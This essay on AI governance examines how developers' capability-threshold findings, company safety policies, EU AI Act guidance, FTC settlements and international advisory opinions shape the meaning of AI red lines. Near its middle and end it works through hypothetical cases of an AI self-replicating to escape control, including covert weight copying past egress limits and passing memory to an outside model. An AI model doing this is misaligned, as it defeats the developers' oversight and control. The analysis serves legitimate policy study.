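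Opus 4 was therefore below the threshold on that trial, but its results on other tests were mixed. It scored 83% on one long virology task, above the 80% that Anthropic had set as evidence of dangerous ability, and 72% on another. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, fewer than the 27 that would have worried Anthropic. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the level.

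Anthropic said in *Activating ASL-3 protections* that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections and might remove them if further tests showed that it didn't. In the meantime it would use classifiers (programs that check requests and answers for help with weapons) and more than 100 security controls against the theft of the model's weights. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* questioned whether Anthropic's tests supported the decision to activate the protections.

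OpenAI had less numerical evidence for its decision on ChatGPT Agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system had crossed the threshold, but that earlier models were already close to it and small improvements add up. Testers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very hard biology questions. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5. Seven other experts thought the agent could greatly help graduate students who had laboratory experience, but they also found that it made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

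*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the agent did about as well overall as o3 on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI classed the agent as High but had not classed o3 that way, so a modest improvement changed the classification. If OpenAI is right that small improvements add up, some model has to be the first to cross the threshold, even if it looks much like the one before.

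OpenAI used three tests as warning signs for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In one, the model completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, up from eight for the previous version. OpenAI considered passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High capability, and treated the model as High because it could no longer rule out that level of capability. Irregular, a security company that tested the model independently, found that it completed none of the full attack scenarios in another benchmark. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls the classification "a conservative deployment posture".

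*RSP Evaluations*, an outsider's summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that Anthropic found the model had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold, which covers known chemical and biological weapons (CB-2 covers new ones). The model could give specific information that might save even experts a good deal of time. Anthropic still concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, but it acknowledged that this took judgment because the model had reached the top of the scale on many of the tests.

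OpenAI's Critical finding for GPT-6 Astra is the clearest of the five. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

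The company released Astra two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI had worked to prevent both malicious use and unauthorised actions by the model, and warned that its safeguards might mistakenly block legitimate work.

Google DeepMind calls its levels Critical Capability Levels, and sets lower "alert thresholds" to give warning before a model reaches one. In August 2025 it found that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had hit the alert threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. This decision resembles its two competitors' precautionary ones, but Google DeepMind claimed only that the model might be approaching the Critical Capability Level.

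Anthropic has also tried to define AI that speeds up AI research. Under its 2025 policy, a model would reach the higher of two levels if it could produce two years of progress, at the field's average rate from 2018 to 2024, in one year. The policy measured progress by effective computing power, which combines bigger training runs with better methods. This definition is more exact than the Global Call's phrase "significantly improving themselves", but it would be hard to tell how much of any faster progress was due to the model. No developer appears to have declared that a model has reached a level of this kind.

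### What a precautionary finding settles

In the first three cases, the companies decided what to do when they could not tell whether a model had crossed the threshold, but they did not change the threshold itself. The ChatGPT Agent decision doesn't show how much help counts as "meaningful", because OpenAI never found that the agent gave that much. A court that decided cases this way would protect the public without clarifying the law.

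People can also drop the caveats from precautionary findings when they repeat them. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex says that OpenAI "cannot be certain" the model has High capability, but Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported. Someone looking for a precedent would probably find Altman's statement first.

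A company's first finding carries over to its later models. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the reasoning version as High in biology "similarly to ChatGPT agent", and again said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. By February 2026 it was applying the same classification to GPT-5.3-Codex because it had done so for other models in the series. In practice, a company that could not rule out a level for one model will rarely rule it out for a stronger one, so it may never have to show that any of its models reached that level.

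### From company policy to law

A determination most directly becomes a precedent when other companies copy it. Anthropic said it hoped its report would help others trying to build similar protections. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, presented OpenAI's decision to classify ChatGPT Agent as High without definitive evidence as a model for other developers. OpenAI made that decision two months after Anthropic's, about a similar danger, but may have reached it independently, because it had been preparing for High capability in biology since at least June.

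Legislators have meanwhile turned the policies themselves into legal duties. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from a research centre on AI governance, says that company frameworks served as a foundation for three of these laws:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that includes their capability thresholds, and to follow it. A violation can cost up to $1 million.
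- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to establish and disclose safety frameworks and to report serious safety incidents.
- The EU's AI Act has a code of practice for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Those who sign it undertake to assess systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, a phrase that the code does not define, as Jackson and colleagues note.

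SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It lets each company choose the capability thresholds that signal such a risk. The law therefore holds Anthropic and OpenAI to their own thresholds, and the same model could exceed one company's threshold but not the other's.

Still, the law gives people outside the company a reason to interpret the words. If California's attorney general accused a developer of ignoring its own framework, a court might have to decide what "significantly help" means in that document. The ruling would bind only that developer, but competitors with similar wording would have to take it seriously.

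Negotiators could also borrow from the policies. The wording of OpenAI's Critical level would fit easily into a treaty annex. But company thresholds are mostly qualitative. Jackson and colleagues consider phrases like "meaningful uplift", meaning a real increase in someone's ability to do harm, too vague for consistent enforcement. They also point out that a capability isn't a measure of risk, since harm depends on who uses the model and how well its targets defend themselves.

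### Companies rewrite their thresholds

Unlike the parties to a treaty, a company can change its safety policy without anyone else's consent, and Anthropic has often done so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. One of the nine came out eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4 and narrowed the range of insiders whose thefts the ASL-3 security rules had to prevent. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post from that week, accused the company of weakening its promises just as they began to matter.

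The largest change came on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. The original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

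*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the rewrite, defends the change. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers made none like them. The author concedes that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself "to the mast", and that Anthropic was to blame. He also thought some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

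Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and according to AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, it acknowledged that measuring capability thresholds had become more uncertain. The new policy weakened the ASL-3 decision as a precedent because it dropped the commitment that gave the next level its force, and because it relies more on an overall judgment of risk than on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

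Some of the revisions have strengthened outside scrutiny. According to Anthropic, version 3.2, from April 2026, lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, request external reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. SB 53 cannot have been the original reason for the February rewrite, because the rewrite's lead author had been pushing for the change for about a year and California passed the law only in September 2025.

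OpenAI has made similar changes. Its 2025 rewrite reduced its levels to two and stopped tracking persuasion as a risk because, OpenAI said, it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. The rewrite also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although AiNews reports that OpenAI promised to stay more protective than the industry norm. A competitor with weaker safeguards could therefore lead both companies to lower their standards.

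SB 53 makes these changes more visible by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But the law does not require anyone else's approval. It may also make a cautious company reluctant to promise much, because a vague framework is harder to violate.

### Whether developers should be the first to decide

Developers know far more about their models than anyone else, and they know it first. OpenAI took 26 days to go from being unable to rule out the Critical level to finding that Astra had reached it, while the OPCW needed almost 20 months to add the Novichoks to its list. A developer can also test a model without its safeguards before release, when a court or treaty committee would probably not know the model existed.

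The obvious objection is that the company interpreting the threshold wants to sell the model. In all five cases the company decided against its short-term interest, accepting extra costs and some annoyed customers. But it could still release the model each time, so a cautious classification was a fairly small sacrifice. Anthropic changed its policy before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind, which suggests that companies would find it much harder to make a decision that blocked a product.

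Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic keeps some of its weapons thresholds and results confidential, although it shares the full assessment with its outside testers. OpenAI publishes a summary of an internal report on its safeguards. Much of this secrecy is justified, since a full account would help someone build a weapon, but a court can't follow a precedent whose reasons it hasn't read. The published evidence can also change. OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment tests for Astra nineteen days after launch, so anyone citing the system card has to say which version.

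The companies' definitions look similar but use different baselines. Anthropic measures a model's help against what people could do with the tools of 2023, while OpenAI relied heavily on comparisons with its own previous models. A developer that compares each model with the last one could find only a small improvement every time, even as the total grew large. Their evidence also differs. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a controlled trial of how much its model helped people plan a biological attack.

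These objections are stronger against treating a company's decision as the final interpretation than against using it as evidence. A tribunal could rely heavily on what Astra did in the tests while giving no weight to OpenAI's opinion that its safeguards were sufficient.

### Which determinations are nearest to hardening

The rule that AI should not help people without specialist training make biological weapons comes closest to being settled, judged by the same five conditions that apply to incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote it into their policies, acted on it within two months of each other, and applied it to later models. No government is likely to argue that AI should give such help.

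A working definition is further off. The two companies agree about the danger but describe it differently, and California's SB 53 uses a third wording, "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing such weapons. That phrase describes the quality of the help without specifying who receives it. If an expert got help that would have been useless to a beginner, the companies' thresholds and SB 53's definition could lead to different conclusions.

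The companies' practice of treating a capability level as reached when they can't rule it out has spread from biology to cyber. Negotiators could adopt this as a rule of proof without agreeing on any threshold. It fits the burden of proof that the IDAIS scientists wanted.

The Critical finding has the strongest factual basis, because OpenAI is reporting the unknown flaws to the software's maintainers, who can confirm that they exist. But only one company has applied the definition so far, and only once. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, described the Critical threshold as sounding extremely high and the High one as rather vague. A state that borrowed the Critical wording would get a fairly clear line, but a great deal of damaging hacking would never cross it.

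### The example clause as a capability level

Suppose Company A's policy has a new level, which a model reaches if it can copy its weights to an outside server and run there without help. The company tests a new model 100 times in a sealed environment, and the model succeeds four times. Company A says it can't rule out that the model has reached the level, and treats it as if it has.

The company then limits how fast data can leave its data centres, as Anthropic began to do in 2025. If the weights take up two terabytes and the limit is five gigabytes an hour, copying them out would take about 17 days, which gives security staff time to notice. The company also requires two people to approve any access to the weights, and releases the model the following week. Company B adopts the same level, California holds both companies to it, and treaty negotiators later use it as their definition of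 "replicate".

They would get a definition that engineers had already tested, which is very useful. It would not cover a system that hands its instructions and memory to another company's model, because Company A never tested for that. It would also not define "explicit human authorisation", because a policy based on capability depends on whether a model can copy itself, regardless of who has approved the copying.

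The companies' practice might even weaken the ban. The Global Call would prohibit AI systems "capable of" replicating without authorisation, which seems to describe Company A's model. Company A released its model anyway, and other companies released similar ones. After a few years, a developer could argue that everyone understands "capable" to mean capable despite the safeguards, and that its own model is therefore legal. Negotiators who want the broader ban would have to reject that reading in the ban's text.

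## How regulators fill in national and EU prohibitions after enactment

The European Union has enacted several AI red lines and left regulators to work out much of what they mean. Article 5 of its AI Act originally banned eight practices, including social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, and software that infers employees' emotions. Two more bans took effect in December 2026. The 135-page *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets the original eight.

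| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 June 2024 | The European Parliament and the Council of member states adopt the AI Act |
| 13 November to 11 December 2024 | The Commission consults the public on its guidelines |
| 2 February 2025 | The bans start to apply |
| 4 February 2025 | The Commission publishes its guidelines |
| 2 August 2025 | Authorities gain the power to fine violators |
| 27 July 2026 | An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, enters into force and adds two bans |
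| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans start to apply |

Companies had to obey the AI Act's first bans for two days before they could read the Commission's interpretation. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, versions in all the EU's languages followed on 29 July 2025, four days before fines became possible. A fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Before August 2025 no authority monitored compliance with the bans, although the Commission pointed out that anyone affected could already sue in a national court.

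### Emotion recognition at work

Article 5(1)(f) forbids companies to sell or use AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. The legislators explained the ban in a recital, a passage of the preamble that helps interpret a law but creates no duties. They doubted that such systems work, since people express emotions in very different ways, and they worried about the imbalance of power between employers and staff.

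The Commission then had to decide what the words covered:

| Question | Wording of the ban | Commission's reading | Commission's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is an emotion? | "emotions" | Emotions and intentions, but not physical states such as pain or fatigue | A broadcaster may count its presenters' smiles, but may not infer that they are happy |
| From what data? | No limit | Only biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm | A system may judge the tone of a written article |
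| Where? | "workplace and education institutions" | Anywhere people work or study, including during recruitment | A call centre may track anger in its customers but not in its staff |
| What is a safety reason? | "safety reasons" | Protecting life and health, but not property | An employer may not measure boredom, unless a lapse would be dangerous, as with hazardous chemicals |

Some of these answers came from the legislators. A recital, for example, excludes pain and fatigue. But the Commission itself inferred the limit to biometric data. The ban doesn't mention such data, but the Act's separate definition of an "emotion recognition system" does, and the Commission applied that definition to the ban for consistency. An employer that scans staff emails for angry wording would therefore escape the ban, though data protection law might still stop it. The law firm Freshfields noted that the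 same definition also extended the ban to inferring intentions, which the ban's text doesn't mention either.

The Commission also added an exception that is not in the Act. A call centre may use emotion recognition to train its staff, provided that the personnel department never sees the results and they can't affect anyone's assessment or promotion. This fits the legislators' concern about the imbalance of power at work, but the Act allows emotion recognition there only for medical or safety reasons. A company that relied on the exception would be in breach if a court read the Act literally.

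The Commission's general approach doesn't settle such doubts. The Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the highest fines, yet it reads "emotions" and "workplace" broadly and the medical and safety exception narrowly.

### How a question reaches the Court of Justice

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission calls the examples in them "merely indicative" and expects authorities to assess each case individually.

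Guidelines can still matter in court. In a 2005 cartel case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission must give reasons if it departs from its own guidelines. But in 2012 it held that a Commission notice on competition law did not bind national authorities. National authorities enforce most of Article 5, so two of them could interpret the same ban differently.

A question about Article 5 would usually reach the Court in this way:

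1. A dispute comes before a national court. A company might appeal against a fine, or an employee might ask for an injunction against a camera system.
2. If the judge is unsure what the ban means, the judge can pause the case and send a question to the Court of Justice. A court whose decisions nobody can appeal must do so, with three exceptions that VATupdate, a tax law blog, lists: the answer could not affect the outcome, the Court has already answered the question, or the meaning is clear.
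3. The Court interprets the ban, usually more than a year later.
4. The national judge applies the interpretation to the facts, and courts in the other member states follow it in later cases.

A company that thinks the guidelines are wrong can't ask the Court directly. It could test its system in a regulatory sandbox under an authority's supervision, but to get the Court to rule it would have to break the guidelines and risk a fine, or wait for a ruling in someone else's dispute.

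### No case under Article 5 yet

No investigation, fine or court reference under Article 5 appears to have become public as of early December 2026. Questions about other parts of the AI Act have reached the Court. Smith's *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (2026) identified two, both about Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. He thought neither could succeed on that basis yet. According to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026), a Bulgarian court has asked whether software that simulates road accidents is a "high-risk AI system".

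The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, but they concerned duties other than the prohibitions. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked developers of general-purpose models about safety and security. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, and asked for those summaries and an explanation of how the companies comply with copyright law.

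When AI has produced something that looks like a red-line violation, the Commission has turned to a law other than the AI Act. In January 2026 it opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, into the social network X over Grok, xAI's chatbot, after sexually explicit fakes and possible child sexual abuse material appeared on the platform (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). At the time, Article 5 of the AI Act did not ban making such images.

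That explanation no longer works for the new bans. On the day they took effect, the Commission again used the Digital Services Act, this time to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The choice was sensible, since these companies mostly distribute the apps and don't make them. But the Commission is therefore building a record of how it interprets the Digital Services Act, and it still has no such record for Article 5.

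Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that had urged the Commission to use its new powers over general-purpose models, said the first three to six months of enforcement were "likely to set the tone for years" (Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

### The bans that followed the Grok scandal

Global outrage over nude images that Grok produced of people without their consent led to the new bans, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The Commission's November 2025 Omnibus proposal contained no such ban, and both the Council and Parliament added one in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, thought that existing laws already did much to address the problem, according to Agence Europe's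 *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*.

Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*), and the final text by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *AI Act*). The lower support does not necessarily reflect doubts about the bans, because both votes covered the whole package, which also delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The bans took effect within a year of the scandal, while the OPCW's listing of the Novichoks took effect more than two years after the Salisbury attack.

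The legislators defined these bans more fully than most of the original eight. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the details. The first ban covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or shows the person in sexual activity. The person's consent lifts the ban only if it is "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". The second ban covers child sexual abuse material. A company that puts a system on the market breaks the rules in either of two cases:

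- It intends the system to produce such material.
- The system's design makes such output foreseeable and repeatable without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent it.

Developers' threshold decisions left open whether a ban on "capable" systems covers a system whose safeguards work. Under this wording, the new bans don't cover such a system, so a company may sell an image generator that could make fake nudes if its safeguards reliably stop it from doing so.

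But "reasonable and adequate" is a standard, and regulators will have to decide what it requires. The recitals' examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. William Fry infers that a company would struggle to defend itself by pointing only to its terms of use. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the new bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so companies must again obey a ban before they can read the final guidance.

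### The American way: settlements as precedent

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, enforces a much vaguer prohibition, mostly by settling cases. Since 1938 the FTC Act has banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. When the FTC thinks a company has broken this ban, it drafts a complaint describing what the company did. The company usually signs a consent order, often lasting 20 years, in which it promises to change its practices without admitting wrongdoing. Each violation of the order can cost the company more than $50,000. The FTC publishes the complaint and the order, and other companies' lawyers study both.

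In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog found that nearly all of the FTC's privacy cases over more than fifteen years had ended in settlements, leaving no meaningful body of court decisions. Companies nevertheless relied on the settlements much as lawyers rely on judgments. The FTC first acted against companies that broke their own published privacy policies, then gradually came to expect reasonable data security even from companies that had not promised it.

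Consent orders are a clear example of de facto precedent, because they legally bind only the companies that sign them. The FTC can seek penalties from other firms that knowingly do something it has already ruled unlawful, but the statute excludes consent orders from this power. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed the FTC to pursue the hotel group Wyndham over poor data security. The court thought the FTC's published complaints could help a company understand the law, but that the consent orders were of little use because the companies that signed them had admitted no liability.

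The FTC has applied the same method to AI. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models built from pictures that users had not properly agreed to share. It required similar deletions from the diet company WW in 2022 and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023. The remedy spread from one order to the next, although no statute mentions it. Rite Aid also agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance after its system wrongly identified customers as likely shoplifters.

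Another AI case shows how easily a regulator can reverse a precedent of this kind. In September 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate detailed customer reviews unrelated to the user's input. Three commissioners supported the case and two opposed it, partly because the tool also had honest uses. One of the opponents, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman in January 2025. That December the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, citing the Trump administration's AI policy.

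### Guidance compared with enforcement

Guidance covers more practices sooner than case-by-case enforcement does. Less than eight months after the EU adopted the AI Act, the Commission had interpreted all eight bans and given dozens of examples. The FTC took more than fifteen years to build up the body of privacy settlements that Solove and Hartzog studied, and it could address a practice only after finding a company to accuse.

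Guidance also gives all companies notice at once, whereas the first company the FTC pursues may learn from the complaint that its conduct was unfair. This is somewhat less harmful in the US because a first violation of the general ban usually carries no civil penalty. In the EU, a first violation can bring a fine of 7% of turnover, so companies there need the warning more.

Neither method provides especially strong democratic control. The Commission's consultation lasted four weeks. Afterwards, 21 campaign groups asked the Commission to clarify that the ban on social scoring covers practices already common in welfare and migration offices, according to Agence Europe's *NGOs call on European Commission to prioritise fundamental rights*. The Commission also consulted Parliament, but Parliament did not vote on the guidelines. In the Rytr case, a change of chairman and majority was enough to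 reverse a policy that Congress had never voted on.

Congress has sometimes approved an agency's interpretation after the fact. In 1980 the FTC wrote that a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. Congress added essentially this test to the FTC Act in 1994, after the agency had used it for 14 years. A test that weighs benefits would not suit a red line, but lawmakers could similarly let regulators try out a definition of "replicate" before writing it into law.

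The greatest weakness of guidance is that mistakes can survive because nobody challenges them, especially when the guidance is too strict. If the Commission is wrong that the emotion recognition ban covers intentions, most employers will not buy such systems, and no dispute will reach a court. If it wrongly allows emotion recognition in staff training, an employee or a trade union has a reason to sue. Over time, courts would correct the lenient mistakes and leave the strict ones in place. Settlements have a similar weakness, since a company may find a trial too expensive and agree to an order it could have defeated.

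Guidance can also go out of date quickly. The Independent's *Europe bans emotion-tracking artificial intelligence under landmark AI rules* reports that some people were already warning of this in February 2025. The Commission has promised to review its guidelines as soon as experience or technology requires. It can change them without new legislation, which is far easier than amending a treaty. But it has set no date for a review, and companies that have built products around the old examples will not welcome new ones.

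### What a treaty body could copy

A treaty secretariat could easily publish guidelines with examples of what is and isn't prohibited, consult on them and revise them. Other parts of these systems depend on a state's power over companies. The AI Office can demand documents from model developers and fine those that give misleading answers. National authorities can take a system off the market. The FTC obtains settlements because companies know it can sue them. National judges refer questions to the Court of Justice because they accept its authority, and the highest courts must do so.

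Treaty parties could give an international regulator such powers, but they would more likely ask each country's own authorities to enforce the ban. The AI Act also exempts systems used for military, defence and national security purposes. A treaty on self-replication with the same exemption would not cover some of the systems that worry states most.

Suppose that the EU enacted the example clause and the Commission wrote guidelines on it. It could borrow from its reading of another ban in Article 5, on building facial recognition databases through "untargeted" scraping, meaning the automatic collection of images without looking for anyone in particular. A company might try to avoid this ban by collecting images of one group at a time until it had nearly everyone. The Commission treats that as untargeted scraping if the end result is functionally the same. Similar guidelines on self-replication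 might include these invented examples:

- Prohibited: an agent copies its weights to a rented server in small pieces, over several weeks, without approval.
- Prohibited: an agent passes its instructions and memory to another company's model on a server that its developer can't reach, so that the model can carry on its work.
- Not prohibited: an agent starts ten more instances of itself on its developer's own servers, and the developer has approved this for the task.
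- Not prohibited: a user asks an assistant to install itself on a second laptop and confirms the request when the assistant asks.

The second example covers the case the full treaty definition missed. But a court might first test it in an appeal against a fine of hundreds of millions of euros. The developer would argue that its agent had copied nothing and that the Commission wants courts to read heavily punished bans narrowly. A judge could well agree, much as the German judges did when they refused to punish the theft of electricity. The legislature would then have to amend the clause, and until it did, every developer in the EU would know that this way of replicating was legal.

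## Asking a court before there is a dispute

States acting together can ask some international courts for an advisory opinion before any dispute arises. For example, the UN General Assembly could ask, before any AI system has tried to replicate itself, what states must do to prevent it. A company, however, can't ask the EU's Court of Justice directly what a ban means.

### How a question reaches the International Court of Justice

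The Court's own guide, ICJ's *Request for Advisory Opinion* (2023), sets out the procedure:

1. A UN body votes to ask a question. The General Assembly and the Security Council may ask any legal question. Specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization (WHO), need the Assembly's authorisation and may ask only about their own activities.
2. The Court notifies all UN member states, and the body that asked sends the relevant documents.
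3. The Court decides which states and international organisations are likely to have useful information. They file written statements, and sometimes comment on each other's.
4. The Court may hold hearings, which are normally public.
5. The judges deliberate and read out their opinion in open court.

A single state can't ask the court for an advisory opinion, so the twenty states that proposed an international AI institution in September 2026 would first have to win a vote in the Assembly. Campaign groups can send in statements, which states may cite, but these don't become part of the case file. The guide doesn't mention companies, so an AI developer would probably have to persuade a government to include its evidence.

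The opinion is not binding because the Court addresses it to the body that asked, and no state is a party to the case. But the Court would probably apply the same reasoning in a later dispute, so states have good reason to take it seriously.

### The nuclear weapons opinion

In 1993 the WHO asked the International Court of Justice whether using nuclear weapons in war would break international law, given their effects on health and the environment. The UN's *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* reports that the Court refused to answer, by eleven votes to three. The WHO has to deal with the health effects of a nuclear attack whether or not the attack was legal, so the judges held that legality was outside the WHO's activities. The International Labour Organization avoided this problem because its question on the right to strike was about one of its own conventions.

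In December 1994 the General Assembly asked a broader question, whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". The text of the opinion, ICJ's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), lists 28 states that filed written statements, including every recognised nuclear power except China. The United States called the question vague and abstract, and warned that an answer could undermine disarmament talks. The Court replied that it may answer any legal question, "abstract or otherwise", and that it would refuse only for compelling reasons. It gave its opinion in July 1996, almost 19 months after the Assembly's vote. UN's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* records the votes:

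| Finding | Vote |
|---|---|
| No law specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| No law bans it completely | 11–3 |
| It must comply with the UN Charter and the law of armed conflict | Unanimous |
| It would "generally" break the law of armed conflict, but the Court can't say whether it would be lawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake | 7–7, decided by the president's casting vote |
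| States must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and complete the negotiations | Unanimous |

The seven judges who voted against the fourth finding disagreed with one another. Judge Guillaume thought the Court should have stated openly that a state may use nuclear weapons as a last resort to survive. Judges Weeramantry and Koroma thought their use was always illegal. Judge Oda thought the Court should never have answered. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026) says that three of the seven voted no only because they wanted an absolute prohibition. The third, besides Weeramantry and Koroma, is presumably Judge Shahabuddeen, but the UN's summary of his dissent reports only his insistence that the Court could and should have given a definite answer "one way or another".

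The judges also disagreed about what it meant to leave the question open. President Bedjaoui warned that nobody should take the Court's uncertainty as a step towards recognising nuclear weapons as lawful. Judge Guillaume concluded that states remain free to act where the law gives them no guidance.

### Why the abstract question left a gap

The Court accepted the Assembly's question partly because it thought it could answer without writing "scenarios" or studying different types of nuclear weapons. The lack of scenarios then made the question hard to answer. The United Kingdom had mentioned a small weapon used against warships on the high seas, which might kill few civilians. But the Court said that no state had specified the precise circumstances that would justify even a limited use, or shown that such a use would not escalate. It could not accept the view that such uses were legal, but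 it also said that it lacked "sufficient elements" to conclude that every use would be illegal.

In a dispute over an actual attack, judges could have asked how large the bomb was, how many civilians were nearby, and whether another weapon would have worked. Without these facts, they had to give one answer that covered every possible attack.

The lack of facts only partly explains the gap. Judge Vereshchetin thought the law itself was inconclusive and that a court giving advice should not fill holes in it. If he was right, the facts of a real attack would have helped only a little. Judge Higgins thought the law provided an answer and that the Court had failed to apply it step by step.

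The words "in any circumstance" made this problem worse, and a question about an AI red line would probably include similar wording. To confirm that a red line has no exceptions, a court has to rule on the most extreme case, which is also the one it knows least about.

The opinion did settle that the law of armed conflict applies to weapons invented after that law was written, which no state had disputed. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024) takes the same position on AI, affirming that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI systems.

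The finding on disarmament talks was unanimous, but it proved hard to enforce. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, sued nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate. In 2016 the Court dismissed the three cases that went ahead, against Britain, India and Pakistan. It held that the Marshall Islands had not shown that a legal dispute existed before it sued.

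### The climate opinions

Three courts gave opinions on climate change between May 2024 and July 2025:

| Court | Who asked | Time taken | Main points |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea | A commission of small island states | 17 months | Greenhouse gas emissions count as marine pollution, and states must take all necessary measures to control them |
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights | Chile and Colombia | 29 months | States must cooperate on climate change and protect human rights from it; conduct that irreversibly damages vital ecosystems is forbidden |
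| International Court of Justice | General Assembly | 28 months | The duty to prevent serious environmental harm covers the climate, even for states outside the climate treaties |

The Tribunal's opinion is the closest to what an AI red line would need, because it applied an old definition to a new problem. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea defines pollution as putting substances or energy into the sea with harmful effects. The definition doesn't mention greenhouse gases, but the sea absorbs carbon dioxide and heat, so the Tribunal held that emissions fit it. If the drafters had listed pollutants instead, the judges would have found it much harder to add one.

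All three courts treated climate duties largely as duties of due diligence. These require a state to take every reasonable measure to prevent harm, but a state that does so complies even if harm follows. IISD's *ITLOS Clarifies State Obligations Under UNCLOS in Relation to Climate Change* notes that the Tribunal called its version of this duty "stringent" because the possible harm was serious and irreversible. Mondaq's *ICJ Climate Advisory Opinion* lists measures the International Court of Justice expects of states, including laws, enforcement, and control over private companies. The Court also treated the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C as the main test of whether states' efforts are adequate.

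These opinions are more definite than the nuclear one mainly because the courts answered different questions. In 2023 the General Assembly asked what states' obligations were and what would follow from a breach. The judges could describe a duty in general terms without having to decide whether some act was always illegal. The International Court of Justice was unanimous, but it did not calculate how much any particular country may emit. An advisory opinion is therefore unlikely to set an exact limit on AI.

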